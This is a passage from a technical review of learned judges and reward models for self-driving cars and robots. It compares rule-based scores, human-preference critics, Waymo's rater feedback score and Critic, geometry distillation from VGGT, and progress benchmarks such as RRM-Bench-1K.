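| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
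| Drivable area | 97.8 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Time to collision | 95.2 | 94.1 | 97.2 |
| Progress | 84.4 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| PDMS | 90.3 | 90.5 | 93.0 |

The judge raised the total score by 0.2 points out of a possible 2.7. It found most of the available progress, but all three safety-related scores fell below those of the planner alone. The total doesn't show that the chosen paths were faster and less safe.

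Selection is difficult for other scorers too. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, trained a small scorer directly on rule-based labels and had it choose among 64 paths per scene. The best path in each scene averaged a PDMS of 99.8, but the chosen path averaged 94.8. Their planner was still among the best on NAVSIM, because it proposed such good paths.

Chen and colleagues describe their results in the abstract as "comparable to rule-based reward calculations". That is generous but defensible for the Bench2Drive experiment, and less accurate for the NAVSIM training results. It is wrong for selection, where the judge achieved about 7% of the gain of a perfect selector, which applies the rule to all four paths.

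### Human choices as the standard

The NAVSIM tests use PDMS to measure success, so they can't show whether PDMS scores driving correctly. Rao and colleagues searched for good alternatives to the human driver's path and found them in about 96,000 scenes. In 55% of these, PDMS scored at least one alternative above the human's path. Where the human's path scored below 95, it lost points almost entirely on progress, so either people often drive too slowly or PDMS overvalues speed.

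Researchers who take human preference as the standard doubt rule-based scores. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that a judge must often decide which of several feasible paths is more appropriate. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge for such comparisons in *DriveCritic*. They first scored human driving on NAVSIM's test set with EPDMS, a rule-based score, and found that it lost points mainly for progress and lane keeping, averaging 0.87 on each. The lane-keeping rule gives 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, whatever the reason.

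They then built 5,730 pairs, each with the human's path and one from a fixed set of trajectories. In 3,289 pairs, one path stays in the lane and the other leaves it but makes more progress. In the other 2,441, the human makes less progress than the alternative, which has perfect marks for everything else.

One of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs. For the training pairs, the researchers assumed the human's path was better in the lane-keeping pairs and had GPT-5 label the progress pairs. GPT-5 had agreed with the researcher on 82% of the progress pairs in the test set, using instructions taken from the labelling guidelines.

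DriveCritic starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a general VLM with 7 billion parameters. It receives three camera views, an overhead map with each path drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the rule's scores for progress and lane keeping. For each of 1,100 training pairs, GPT-5 was given the better path and wrote out the reasoning, which DriveCritic learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded DriveCritic for choosing the path labelled as better.

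The finished judge agreed with the researcher on 76.0% of test pairs. GPT-5 without the special instructions agreed on 55.2%, and EPDMS on 41.4%, which is worse than guessing. But Song and colleagues drew the pairs from situations where they expected EPDMS to fail, so the 41.4% doesn't measure how accurate EPDMS is in ordinary driving. In the progress pairs, EPDMS favours the faster path by construction, so it was bound to be wrong whenever the researcher preferred the human's path.

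The labels also strongly favour the human driver's path, which the researcher preferred in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs (78%). A program that always chose the human's path would therefore have beaten DriveCritic. DriveCritic isn't told which path is human, but it could have learned to recognise human-looking paths. A later test in *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It removed the ambiguous pairs, leaving 862, and DriveCritic was right on 76.3% of them, compared with 70.5% for choosing the path closest to the human's.

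DriveCritic also changed its choice in 18% of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths. It depends on one person's judgement, and the team did not measure whether other drivers would agree with that person.

### Waymo's rater feedback score

Waymo, which operates driverless cars, uses trained raters to grade possible paths for a car. Its WOD-E2E dataset has 4,021 recordings of rare situations, each 20 seconds long. In each recording used for scoring, the raters find the moment when the car has to make an important decision and grade three possible paths for the next five seconds. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

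A planner's path is then scored by its distance from the graded ones. For a car at 11 m/s or more, a path matches a graded path if it is within 1.0 m sideways and 4.0 m lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. At lower speeds these limits shrink, to as little as half. A matching path gets the rater's grade, s. Otherwise, it gets

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the error divided by the limit, in whichever direction is worse. The planner gets the best result from the three graded paths at each of the two moments, and the final score is the average, with a minimum of 4.

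Suppose the only nearby graded path has 9 points, and the planner is 1.5 m to its side after three seconds. The planner gets 9 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.8 for that moment. If it is back within the limits after five seconds, it gets 9 at that point, and its final score is 5.9.

The method handles birds, debris and justified swerves without a separate rule for each, but only in scenes that people have graded. It also can't identify a good path that no rater considered, so it can give that path the minimum score of 4, the same as a path that turns right when every graded path turns left.

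Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, used the grades as a reward and raised a planner's score from 7.70 to 8.21 on recordings not used in training. They first changed the scoring formula, partly because a path could wander between the two scored moments without losing points.

### Letting Gemini make the comparisons

Human grading takes a lot of time, so *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a VLM could supply the preferences. The researchers, most of them at Waymo, started with a model that predicts 12 possible paths for the car. Gemini 2.5 Pro received camera images from the last four seconds, an overhead view of each path, and the car's speed and route. It described the scene, the important objects and the risks, and then chose one path. Pairing the chosen path with each of the other 11 gave 11 comparisons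 per scene.

The driving model then trained on these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a chosen path w and a rejected path l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

Here π is the probability the model now gives a path, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the change in a path's log probability as its utility. With β = 1, doubling the chosen path's probability and halving the other's lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22.

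| Training | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.29 |
| Gemini's comparisons alone | 7.44 |
| Imitation of the raters' favourite path | 7.84 |
| Imitation plus human comparisons | 8.01 |
| Imitation plus Gemini's comparisons | 8.16 |

Gemini's comparisons helped, but most of the improvement came from copying paths that people had chosen. Used alone, Gemini's comparisons moved the model further from the raters' favourite path, raising the average error from 3.11 to 3.79 m. The last two rows don't prove that Gemini has better judgement than the raters, because it supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene and they supplied three. Its advantage may simply be that it can compare more paths than people can before they tire. Gemini is used only to prepare the training data, so its slowness doesn't affect the car.

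A scorer trained on human driving can also match it more closely than a written rule does. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), the paths a learned scorer chose from 133 options were on average 1.56 m from the expert's path over six seconds, compared with 3.76 m for a rule-based selector. But this distance measures imitation, and a path far from the expert's can be just as good.

### Waymo's Critic

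Waymo also uses a learned judge, the Critic, in its own development. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator and the Critic, all built from one foundation model. A large version of the Critic produces training signals for a smaller one, which can process far more driving.

The Critic helps to train the Driver through reinforcement learning in simulation, and it also searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to that driving, trains the Driver on them and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. The new Driver goes onto the road only after a separate safety review.

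By August 2026, the Critic was examining millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It assesses whether the driving is safe and legal, with smooth turns and comfortable braking. Waymo argues that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". That is a good reason for a separate judge, but the Critic and the Driver share a foundation model, so they may share blind spots. Neither post gives figures for the Critic's accuracy.

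Waymo, which has the most driverless experience of the companies discussed here, combines learned judgement with measured state and fixed limits. It uses lidar and radar as well as a VLM's reading of camera images, and says that VLMs on their own are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. A separate system in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

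### One scene, three standards

An example from Song and colleagues shows how the standards can conflict. Path A moves briefly to the left to keep a safe distance from something beside the lane. Path B stays in the lane but makes less progress than it could. Suppose A scores 1 for progress and 0 for lane keeping, B scores 0.7 for progress and 1 for lane keeping, and both get full marks for everything else. Suppose also that A crosses a solid line.

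| Standard | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (EPDMS) | 14/16 = 0.88 | 14.5/16 = 0.91 | B |
| Rule plus VLM labels (DriveReward's combined score) | 15/16 = 0.94 | 14.5/16 = 0.91 | A |
| Human choice (DriveCritic's annotator) | – | – | A |

With these weights, EPDMS scores staying in the lane higher unless doing so loses more than 40% of the possible progress. DriveReward's formula has no lane-keeping term, so A loses only 1/16 for the solid line, if the VLM recognises the line. The annotator preferred A because moving over was sensible in that situation, but did not quantify the preference.

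EPDMS partly fixes this by ignoring a rule violation when the human driver broke the same rule. If the driver in this scene had moved left too, A would score 1 and win. But this filter needs a recording of a human driving through the same scene, and it makes the rule depend on a human choice as well.

DriveJudge uses a VLM to choose which of seven EPDMS rules should apply. A program scores the chosen rules, and the result is the weighted average of those scores. In this scene, DriveJudge could drop lane keeping and give A full marks. In a real example, a car entered the opposite lane to get around a construction zone. EPDMS penalised it heavily, but DriveJudge gave it 1.00.

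Sun, Xie and colleagues collected 33,577 short clips that people had marked as reasonable or unreasonable driving. They kept 1,083 for testing and trained DriveJudge's VLM on the rest. If people approved of a clip but a rule gave it a low score, the VLM learned that the rule didn't apply there. On the 862 pairs from DriveCritic, DriveJudge agreed with the human label 82.8% of the time, 6.5 points more than DriveCritic. This result supports using a VLM to interpret the situation and a program to measure distances.

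One risk of the design is that the VLM can switch off any of the seven rules, including the collision check. It also still needs boxes and maps, so it doesn't remove the labelling cost that made learned judges attractive. Sun, Xie and colleagues have not yet used it as a reward or tested it in a simulator where the car's actions change the scene.

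## The case for taking geometry from vision foundation models

A vision foundation model could supply, from the camera image, some of the geometry that DriveJudge takes from annotated boxes and maps. Other people have already collected the data from which these models learned about shape and depth, and the models can process images of places that nobody has labelled. If a judge could use what they have learned, developers would need little more than some extra computing to give it depth information.

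Some researchers train the judge to reproduce the foundation model's internal features, a method called feature distillation, which DriveReward uses. Others leave the foundation model unchanged and train a small scoring network on top of it.

### What image features already contain

A vision model divides an image into small patches and computes a list of numbers, or feature vector, for each. Researchers test what these vectors contain by training a small network, called a probe, to predict something such as depth from them. They freeze the vision model so that this training can't change it. If the probe does well on new images, the information must already have been in the vectors.

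*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) tested whether features encode the 3D structure of a scene and represent the same surface consistently from different viewpoints. It found several limitations in the models of the time. The results in *ImageNet3D* (2024) are more encouraging. Models trained without any 3D labels contained a reasonable amount of information about which way an object was facing, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, did best. This is the main evidence that a judge can get some geometry from a model trained without 3D labels.

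### How VGGT reconstructs a scene

DriveReward takes its geometry from VGGT, a model built specifically for 3D reconstruction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, designed it to replace slower methods that match points between photographs and then refine the result in many small steps. VGGT takes between one and several hundred images of a scene. In a single pass, it predicts for each image:

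- the camera's rotation, position and field of view, as nine numbers
- a depth map, with a distance for every pixel
- a point map, with the 3D position of whatever each pixel shows, measured from the first camera
- features for following a chosen point from one image to the next

DINOv2 turns the image patches into feature vectors. VGGT then updates these in 24 rounds, each comparing patches within one image and then across all the images. Small output networks convert the final vectors into depth, points and camera positions. Other systems reuse the vectors themselves.

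VGGT has about 1.2 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it for nine days on 64 processors, using at least 17 datasets that came with 3D annotations. Some of these came from depth sensors, some from synthetic scenes, and some from the older reconstruction methods. The training loss adds up the errors in the four outputs:

L = L(camera) + L(depth) + L(points) + 0.05 × L(tracking)

On ETH3D, a standard reconstruction test, VGGT had 18% lower error than the earlier system MASt3R and took about 0.2 seconds per scene instead of 9.

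Images alone don't determine the scale of a scene, so Wang and colleagues train VGGT to predict relative distances rather than metres. They divide all true distances by the average distance of the scene's points from the first camera. A 5 cm gap in a scene where that average is 2 m and a 10 cm gap in a scene where it is 4 m both become 0.025. A judge that uses VGGT's features has to learn the scale from something else, such as the camera's usual height above the road.

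Even so, VGGT's features contain more geometric information than those of a typical robot policy. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang, Lin et al., 2026) used indoor photographs to probe VGGT and GR00T-N1.5, a robot policy built on a VLM.

| Features | Depth error (root mean square) | Pixels within 25% of true depth | Surface direction within 30° |
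|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T's VLM | 0.73 m | 63% | 34% |
| VGGT | 0.41 m | 89% | 45% |

A better probe might extract more from either model. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) also cautions that depth is not always the best measure for comparing different kinds of model. But the gap is large enough to make passing VGGT's knowledge to a VLM a reasonable idea.

### Copying the features into a driving judge

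Chen and colleagues do this in DriveReward with what they call a geometry adapter. For each training image, the process works as follows:

1. VGGT computes its feature vectors for the image. These are the targets.
2. The judge produces some extra output vectors in addition to its written reasoning and scores.
3. The adapter, a small network, projects the extra vectors into VGGT's feature space, so that the two sets are comparable.
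4. The loss measures the squared distance between the projected vectors and the targets.
5. Training adjusts the adapter and the judge together to reduce this distance, while the judge also learns to write the right text.

If f₁ to fₖ are the judge's extra vectors, g₁ to gₖ are VGGT's targets and A is the adapter, the geometry loss is

L(geometry) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖A(fᵢ) − gᵢ‖²

Suppose there are two vectors with two numbers each. For the first, the adapter outputs (0.6, 0.2) and VGGT's target is (1.0, −0.1), so the squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. For the second, the adapter outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the target is (0.5, 0.4), so the squared distance is 0.01. The loss is the average, (0.25 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.13. If the next training step moves only the first output, a fifth of the way to its target, to (0.68, 0.14), its squared distance falls to 0.16 and the loss to 0.085.

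No single number in a target vector has a meaning of its own, such as depth. The hope is that the judge can predict the numbers well only if its own features come to represent the layout of the scene, and that this will improve its scores. VGGT is needed only during training, not when the judge scores a path.

### How much the module helps

To measure the benefit, Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each version on the same 5,000 samples.

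| Version of the judge | Collision accuracy | Drivable-area accuracy | Legality accuracy | Average progress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.58% | 81.24% | 97.64% | 0.231 |
| Without the geometry module | 79.04% | 80.88% | 97.20% | 0.252 |
| Without pretraining on driving questions | 80.52% | 81.06% | 97.48% | 0.236 |
| Without written reasoning | 71.26% | 73.60% | – | 0.416 |

The geometry module raises accuracy by 1.54 points on collisions (77 more correct verdicts out of 5,000) and by 0.36 points on the drivable area (18 more). Written reasoning adds 9.32 points on collisions, about 6 times as much, and 7.64 points on the drivable area, about 21 times as much.

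The module's gains are also small enough that chance could explain some of them. With accuracy near 80% and 5,000 samples, the difference between two independent tests has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The collision result is just under two standard errors from zero, and the drivable-area result is less than half of one. Both versions judged the same samples, so counting the samples on which they disagreed would allow a more precise comparison, but Chen and colleagues report neither that count nor repeated training runs. These numbers support at most a small benefit for collisions and progress.

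The drivable-area result is the more disappointing one, because leaving the road is Chen and colleagues' example of a mistake that needs geometry to recognise. Better geometry should have helped most there, because the edge of the road doesn't move. A collision depends partly on the speed of other vehicles, which a single image doesn't show.

Chen and colleagues also credit the model's architecture and two-stage training for its 8.4-point lead on collisions over a plain fine-tuned version of the same base model. Removing the geometry module lowers the score by 1.54 points and removing the first training stage lowers it by 0.06, so the two don't obviously account for the lead. Each could partly compensate for the other's absence, but confirming this would require testing the model with both removed.

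### Which labels the module saves

Chen and colleagues say the module lets the judge learn spatial constraints "without requiring dense 3D annotations". This is true of the features, since VGGT produces the targets from ordinary images.

The scores depended on annotations, because the collision and drivable-area labels came from NAVSIM's annotated scenes. Without those annotations, the judge would have had no information about which paths end in a crash. VGGT's own training also relied on 3D data, although Chen and colleagues didn't have to collect it.

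However, developers could run the distillation on unlabelled video. To show that the module reduces the need for labels, they would have to train the judge on a fraction of the labelled paths, with and without the module, and compare the results.

Training can still require 3D data in other ways. *GeoAlign* (2026), a method for robot policies, first trains its geometry branch on robot recordings with measured depth, then discards the part that predicts depth. The finished policy needs only colour images, but the training recordings require depth cameras. Recording depth takes far less labour than drawing boxes by hand, so it may still be worthwhile.

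### Rewarding DINO, a judge built on frozen features

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) skips the copying and builds a judge directly on DINOv3, using a small, frozen version with 21 million parameters. The judge receives two images of the same moment, one from a camera on the gripper, and a sentence describing the goal.

DINOv3 divides each image into 1,024 patches and computes 384 numbers for each. The judge compresses these to four numbers per patch but keeps the patches in order, so it still has information about where things are. A small network then turns the numbers from both images into one score. The goal sentence controls this network by scaling and shifting its intermediate values x:

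γ ⊙ x + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. Another small network computes γ and β from the sentence, so the same picture of an open door can score high for "open the door" and low for "close the door".

Krack and colleagues train the judge on pairs of moments from the same task. If s₁ is its score for the better moment and s₂ its score for the worse one, the loss is

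log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂) / 2))

This is the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices, with the scores divided by 2. Here, the simulator's handwritten reward formula, which uses exact positions, determines which moment is better, rather than a person.

The training data cover 24 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, with 770 trajectories and about 169,000 distinct moments. Half-solved and spoiled attempts are easy to produce in a simulator. Krack and colleagues produced them by letting an expert policy solve the task, switching to random actions until the task was no longer solved, and then letting the expert take over again. The judge therefore trained on many states that no demonstration would contain.

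On new recordings of these tasks, the judge ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. New wordings of the goal lowered its accuracy by only 0.002. After calibration, its confidence in a ranking was off by 4.3 percentage points on average, or by 0.1 points with a more flexible method.

The judge did worse at closing a drawer, which it had not trained on, than at opening one, which it had. On expert attempts, its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's τ) was 0.94 for opening and 0.72 for closing. With random attempts included, it ranked only 51% of the closing pairs correctly. Krack and colleagues attribute this mostly to the simulator's reward for closing, which is nearly all-or-nothing, while the judge's scores change gradually.

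Accuracy also fell for the pairs with the largest differences in reward, which ought to be the easiest. In many of these, the two moments looked similar but one came just after something had gone wrong. Krack and colleagues give the example of an object slipping from the gripper, where the judge cannot identify the exact frame of the slip. The slip is hard to see at first because successive frames in most of these tasks are 1/80 of a second apart, and an object in free fall drops less than a millimetre in that time. It drops about 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The reward formula can respond to the lost grip at once, but the judge cannot detect it until the image visibly changes. The judge also has no memory of earlier frames that could help it recognise the start of a movement.

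The judge was still useful for reinforcement learning. Krack and colleagues trained policies from scratch on eight of the tasks, using the simulator's success signal plus a bonus for improvement:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ(s) and φ(s′) are the judge's scores before and after an action, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, unrelated to the γ above. If γ is treated as 1, a robot that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6 gains 0.4 and loses it again if it undoes its work, so it can't collect rewards by going back and forth. The success signal alone was enough for a few tasks. Most of the others needed either this bonus or the simulator's own dense reward, and one, an assembly task, remained unsolved with all three.

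This shows that image features can replace a handwritten formula, at least where the formula exists. The simulator supplied the rankings for training the judge and the success signal for training the policies. It also gave the policies exact object positions. On a real arm, Krack and colleagues only plotted the judge's scores for successful attempts at picking up a cube, with no true reward for comparison. They note that the same loss would work with human preferences or success labels instead of simulator rewards, but they haven't tried this at scale.

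It is also unclear how much of the result is due to DINOv3, because the paper doesn't compare it with another image model. Good features don't guarantee a good judge, since ReWiND's small network also uses frozen encoders and did hardly better than chance in Robometer's tests.

### The same idea in robot policies and video models

More evidence on feature distillation comes from systems that act or generate video. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Forcing*, trained a robot policy to match VGGT's features while it learned from demonstrations. They compared directions instead of distances, with the loss

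L(align) = −(1/N) Σᵢ cos(A(xᵢ), gᵢ)

where x₁ to x_N are the policy's features for the image patches. The table shows the policy's average success on LIBERO with different models as the target.

| Target of the distillation | What the target model learned from | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7% |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 94.1% |
| VGGT | Images with 3D annotations | 96.9% |

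VGGT gave the best result, but models with no 3D training gave a third of the same gain. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any good visual target.

The gain also depended on which of the policy's 32 layers Li and colleagues aligned. Aligning layer 24 raised success on the longest tasks from 86.2% to 94.2%, while aligning layer 1, 16 or 32 instead lowered it to between 83.0% and 84.8%. The method looks most useful when demonstrations are scarce, since the policy reached 75.8% success with 5% of the training data. On a real robot that stacked glass cups under changing light, the distillation raised success by 47.5 percentage points.

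*Geometry Forcing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a model that generates video as a camera moves through a house. Wu and colleagues warn that the squared distance, which DriveReward uses, can make training unstable because features in different networks have different typical sizes. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, but their squared distance is 4. Wu and colleagues therefore align the directions first and use a separate small network to predict the full target, including its size.

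Aligning the video generator with VGGT reduced the distance between the statistics of generated and real long videos from 364 to 243. Aligning it with a general image model that had no 3D training reduced the distance to 297. VGGT had no advantage on a more direct measure of geometry, which tests whether points stay in consistent 3D positions from frame to frame. Both methods reduced the error on that test from 0.3575 to 0.3337.

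### Tests that found little or no gain

Several 2026 studies cast doubt on how much a strong policy benefits from added geometry. Yang and colleagues combined VGGT with GR00T-N1.5 in three ways: adding VGGT's features before the language model, adding them after it, and distillation as in *Spatial Forcing*. They tested each version 600 times in simulated kitchens.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
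| GR00T-N1.5 alone | 71.7% |
| VGGT features before the language model | 69.7% |
| VGGT features after the language model | 71.0% |
| Distillation from VGGT | 68.3% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, even though the geometric information did reach the model. When Yang and colleagues probed the first combined version for depth, the error was 0.44 m, almost as low as VGGT's own. A model can evidently contain much better depth information without performing its task any better.

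The results were more favourable with a single camera, where success rose significantly, from 17.2% to 21.5%. This is relevant to DriveReward, which also has only one camera. With VGGT's features, a real humanoid robot reached the object in 84.4% of attempts, up from 57.8%. But overall success, which also requires the robot to hold on to the object, rose only from 22.2% to 27.8%, which could be chance.

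After the same extra training on kitchen tasks, GR00T succeeded 72.2% of the time without VGGT and 75.2% with it. Even if VGGT had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance in about one test in six, so Yang and colleagues' further conclusion that VGGT gives a clear advantage after this training is too strong.

Their paper also gives a reason to be cautious about small gains in general. They ran one trained policy ten times on the same scenes, with 50 attempts per run. Its success rate ranged from 12% to 28% only because of randomness in how it generates actions.

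*Relational Geometry Forcing for World Action Models* (2026) tests distillation in policies that predict future video as well as actions. Matching VGGT's features patch by patch raised success on LIBERO by 0.25 to 0.40 percentage points, or five to eight more successes in 2,000 attempts. In the one setting that tested both as targets, DINOv2 did slightly better than VGGT. Extending the matching to the features that control actions made the policies slightly worse than policies trained without distillation.

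The paper's own method instead copies the similarities between patches. If VGGT's features for two patches are similar, the policy's features for those patches should be equally similar, even if the feature values themselves differ from VGGT's. This raised success by 0.55 to 1.05 points in simulation, and from 80 to 92 out of 140 attempts on a real robot. The copying method may therefore matter more than the choice of foundation model, and DriveReward copies features patch by patch.

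*Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports a related problem in VLMs that answer questions about space. These models often ignore added geometry features and rely on how things look in the flat image. The paper's remedy is to hide parts of the ordinary image features during training so that the model has to use the geometry. *GeoReader* (2026) points out that neither adding nor copying geometry features teaches a model how they relate to words such as "behind" or "closer". A judge needs to make that connection because its task is given as a sentence.

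These problems may be solvable. *GT-VLM* (November 2026) combines geometry and image features in a VLM and averages 62.87% on eight tests of spatial reasoning, 3.59 points above a strong competitor. The competitor differs in other ways, so the lead may not come from geometry alone.

### What static geometry leaves out

Even a perfect reconstruction gives only the positions of surfaces at one moment. An empty jug and a full one can have the same shape, but only the full one will slip out of a weak grip. A firm and a loose hold on a rigid mug may differ by less than a millimetre. On the road, whether a path is safe depends on friction. A car at 15 m/s needs about 14 m to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.8) and about 57 m on a slippery surface (0.2), although the two roads have the same geometry.

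VGGT also has trouble with some of the objects robots handle most. Wang and colleagues say it copes with slight changes of shape but fails when a scene deforms substantially, as a shirt does when a robot folds it. In the simulated kitchens, its depth estimates had a root-mean-square error of about 9 cm, more than the 5 cm that can separate a successful grasp from a miss.

A general VLM can make up for part of this by recognising materials. It may have learned that ice is slippery and that a full jug is heavy, and a judge that combines such knowledge with good geometry should do better than a judge with only one of them. The grip on a mug is harder to infer from appearance, and measuring it directly requires touch or force sensors.

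## Do scores follow what happened or how far the video has run?

Geometry describes a single moment, but most judges have to score a whole rollout. In a successful demonstration, time passes, the robot moves purposefully and the task advances, so a judge whose score rises with any one of these will look accurate. But when a robot wipes a table and the stain stays, or puts a cup in place and then knocks it over, time passes and the robot moves, yet the task is left undone.

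If general pretraining is enough to make a VLM a good judge, one that can describe a fallen cup should also lower its score when the cup falls. If judges need recordings of failures, those trained without them should miss the fall. A rule that computes the score from measurements of the task state follows that state by design, but only where those measurements are available.

### A perfect score for a clock

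Papers on progress judges often report VOC, the correlation of scores with time. Many judges also learn from the corresponding assumption that later moments of a successful demonstration are closer to the goal. Zhang and colleagues identify this assumption in their survey.

Here is an invented rollout in which a robot has to put two cans in a box. The clock in the last row is the elapsed time divided by the length of the video, calculated without using any images.

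| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Start | First can in | Can knocked out | Robot reaches for it | Can back in | Both cans in |
| Task state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The clock has a VOC of 1.00. A judge that reported the task state exactly would have a VOC of 0.65, because it lowers its score when the can falls out. The clock's score also ends at 1 on every video, including failures, so its final scores cannot rank the videos.

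VOC is more defensible on clean demonstrations, where nothing goes wrong and a low value does point to a bad judge.

### How RRM-Bench-1K labels a rollout

RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published in November 2026, has 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies control the robots, so the failures are ones that policies actually make. Several videos can show the same attempt, from different cameras or paired with a narrower instruction.

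The labels come from a three-step process:

1. For each task, the researchers list the units that earn credit, such as each object that has to reach a certain place. They also decide when a unit loses its credit. A book has to stay on the shelf, but a required action still counts after the robot has moved on.
2. Annotators go through the video frame by frame and mark completions, failed attempts, losses and retries.
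3. A program turns the units and events into a score over time.

In one rollout, a robot puts books back on a shelf and then sweeps the shelf off the table at 19.6 seconds. The task-state label drops to 0. Liang and colleagues' second label, which adds up completed actions, ends at 0.25. The two labels end at different values in 73 rollouts, more than a third of the total.

Three groups of videos, which the benchmark calls suites, concentrate on cases where a judge could mistake something else for progress:

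- The robot makes the right movement without the required effect, such as pressing a switch that doesn't flip.
- It handles the wrong object, chooses the wrong destination or skips a required step.
- It achieves something and later loses it.

A fourth suite tests what happens when the camera view hides the outcome.

The benchmark reports VOC alongside two measures that a clock cannot pass. The first is rank agreement (Kendall's τ) between a judge's final scores and how much of the task the robot had completed, among attempts at the same task. The second is an F1 score for falls. It uses the judge's scores at one-second intervals and covers each second in which the task state changed. Precision P is the share of the judge's falls that were real, and recall R is the share of real falls that the judge caught:

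F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The test contains 17,381 changes in task state, of which 1,702 are falls.

### Good rankings, missed falls

The table shows results for some of the 27 evaluators, each using one camera. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are general VLMs. Flora-Rewarder (27 billion parameters) and VLAC-Cut (30 billion) are judges trained on robot data.

| Evaluator | VOC | Rank agreement of final scores | F1 on falls |
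|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

The best final scores are useful for picking out the more complete attempts. In 28 tasks whose attempts ended differently, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept only the top tenth of rollouts by score, 100% of Robometer's selections and 93% of RoboReward's were fully complete, compared with 47% for a random tenth.

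TOPReward did worse than chance at picking the best attempt (38%), which conflicts with the good success detection its developers reported. One likely cause is that the benchmark rescaled TOPReward's scores within each rollout, which can give a failed attempt a high score.

Scores during a rollout are much less reliable. No single-camera evaluator exceeded an F1 of 0.37 on falls. RoboReward had a high VOC but the worst result on falls in the table, partly because it gives only five grades. Its score didn't change in 73% of the seconds tested. Most other specialised judges had the opposite problem, and the median one lowered its score in a quarter of the seconds when the task was advancing.

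The F1 figures depend on one debatable labelling choice. The program gives some credit during an attempt and removes it if the attempt fails. These failed attempts account for 863 of the 1,702 falls. A judge that withheld credit until the can was in the box would be marked wrong on both the rise and the fall, although many people would consider it right, so a low F1 doesn't prove that a judge missed something important.

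The results for other kinds of fall show that the problem is real, however. General VLMs that received the whole video caught between 12% and 39% of the 704 falls that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of the 54 that followed a placement in the wrong spot. In one video, a robot put a product in the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full marks. A wrong placement is harder to catch than a drop because it looks like success unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction.

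Judges respond better to the loss of something already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these losses, and an updated 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%. But the benchmark has only 66 such losses, from seven rollouts, so one unusual video could change these figures considerably.

Liang and colleagues also tested directly whether scores follow time. They selected 131 rollouts that had setbacks or ended incomplete, and compared how closely each evaluator's scores correlated with elapsed time and with the task state. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores tracked time more closely than task state in most rollouts. This happened in 75% of rollouts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so this is weaker evidence than the missed falls.

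### Asking about two frames or the whole video

Liang and colleagues ask general VLMs the same question in two ways. A Pair query contains two frames, one second apart, and the model labels the second as closer to the goal (+1) or further from it (−1). A Sequence query contains one frame per second from the whole video, in order, and the model scores each frame's completion from 0 to 100.

The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's precision and recall as counts per 100 real falls in the task state. A false alarm is a fall in the model's score while the task state was rising.

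| Query | Real falls caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 36 | 73 | 0.340 |
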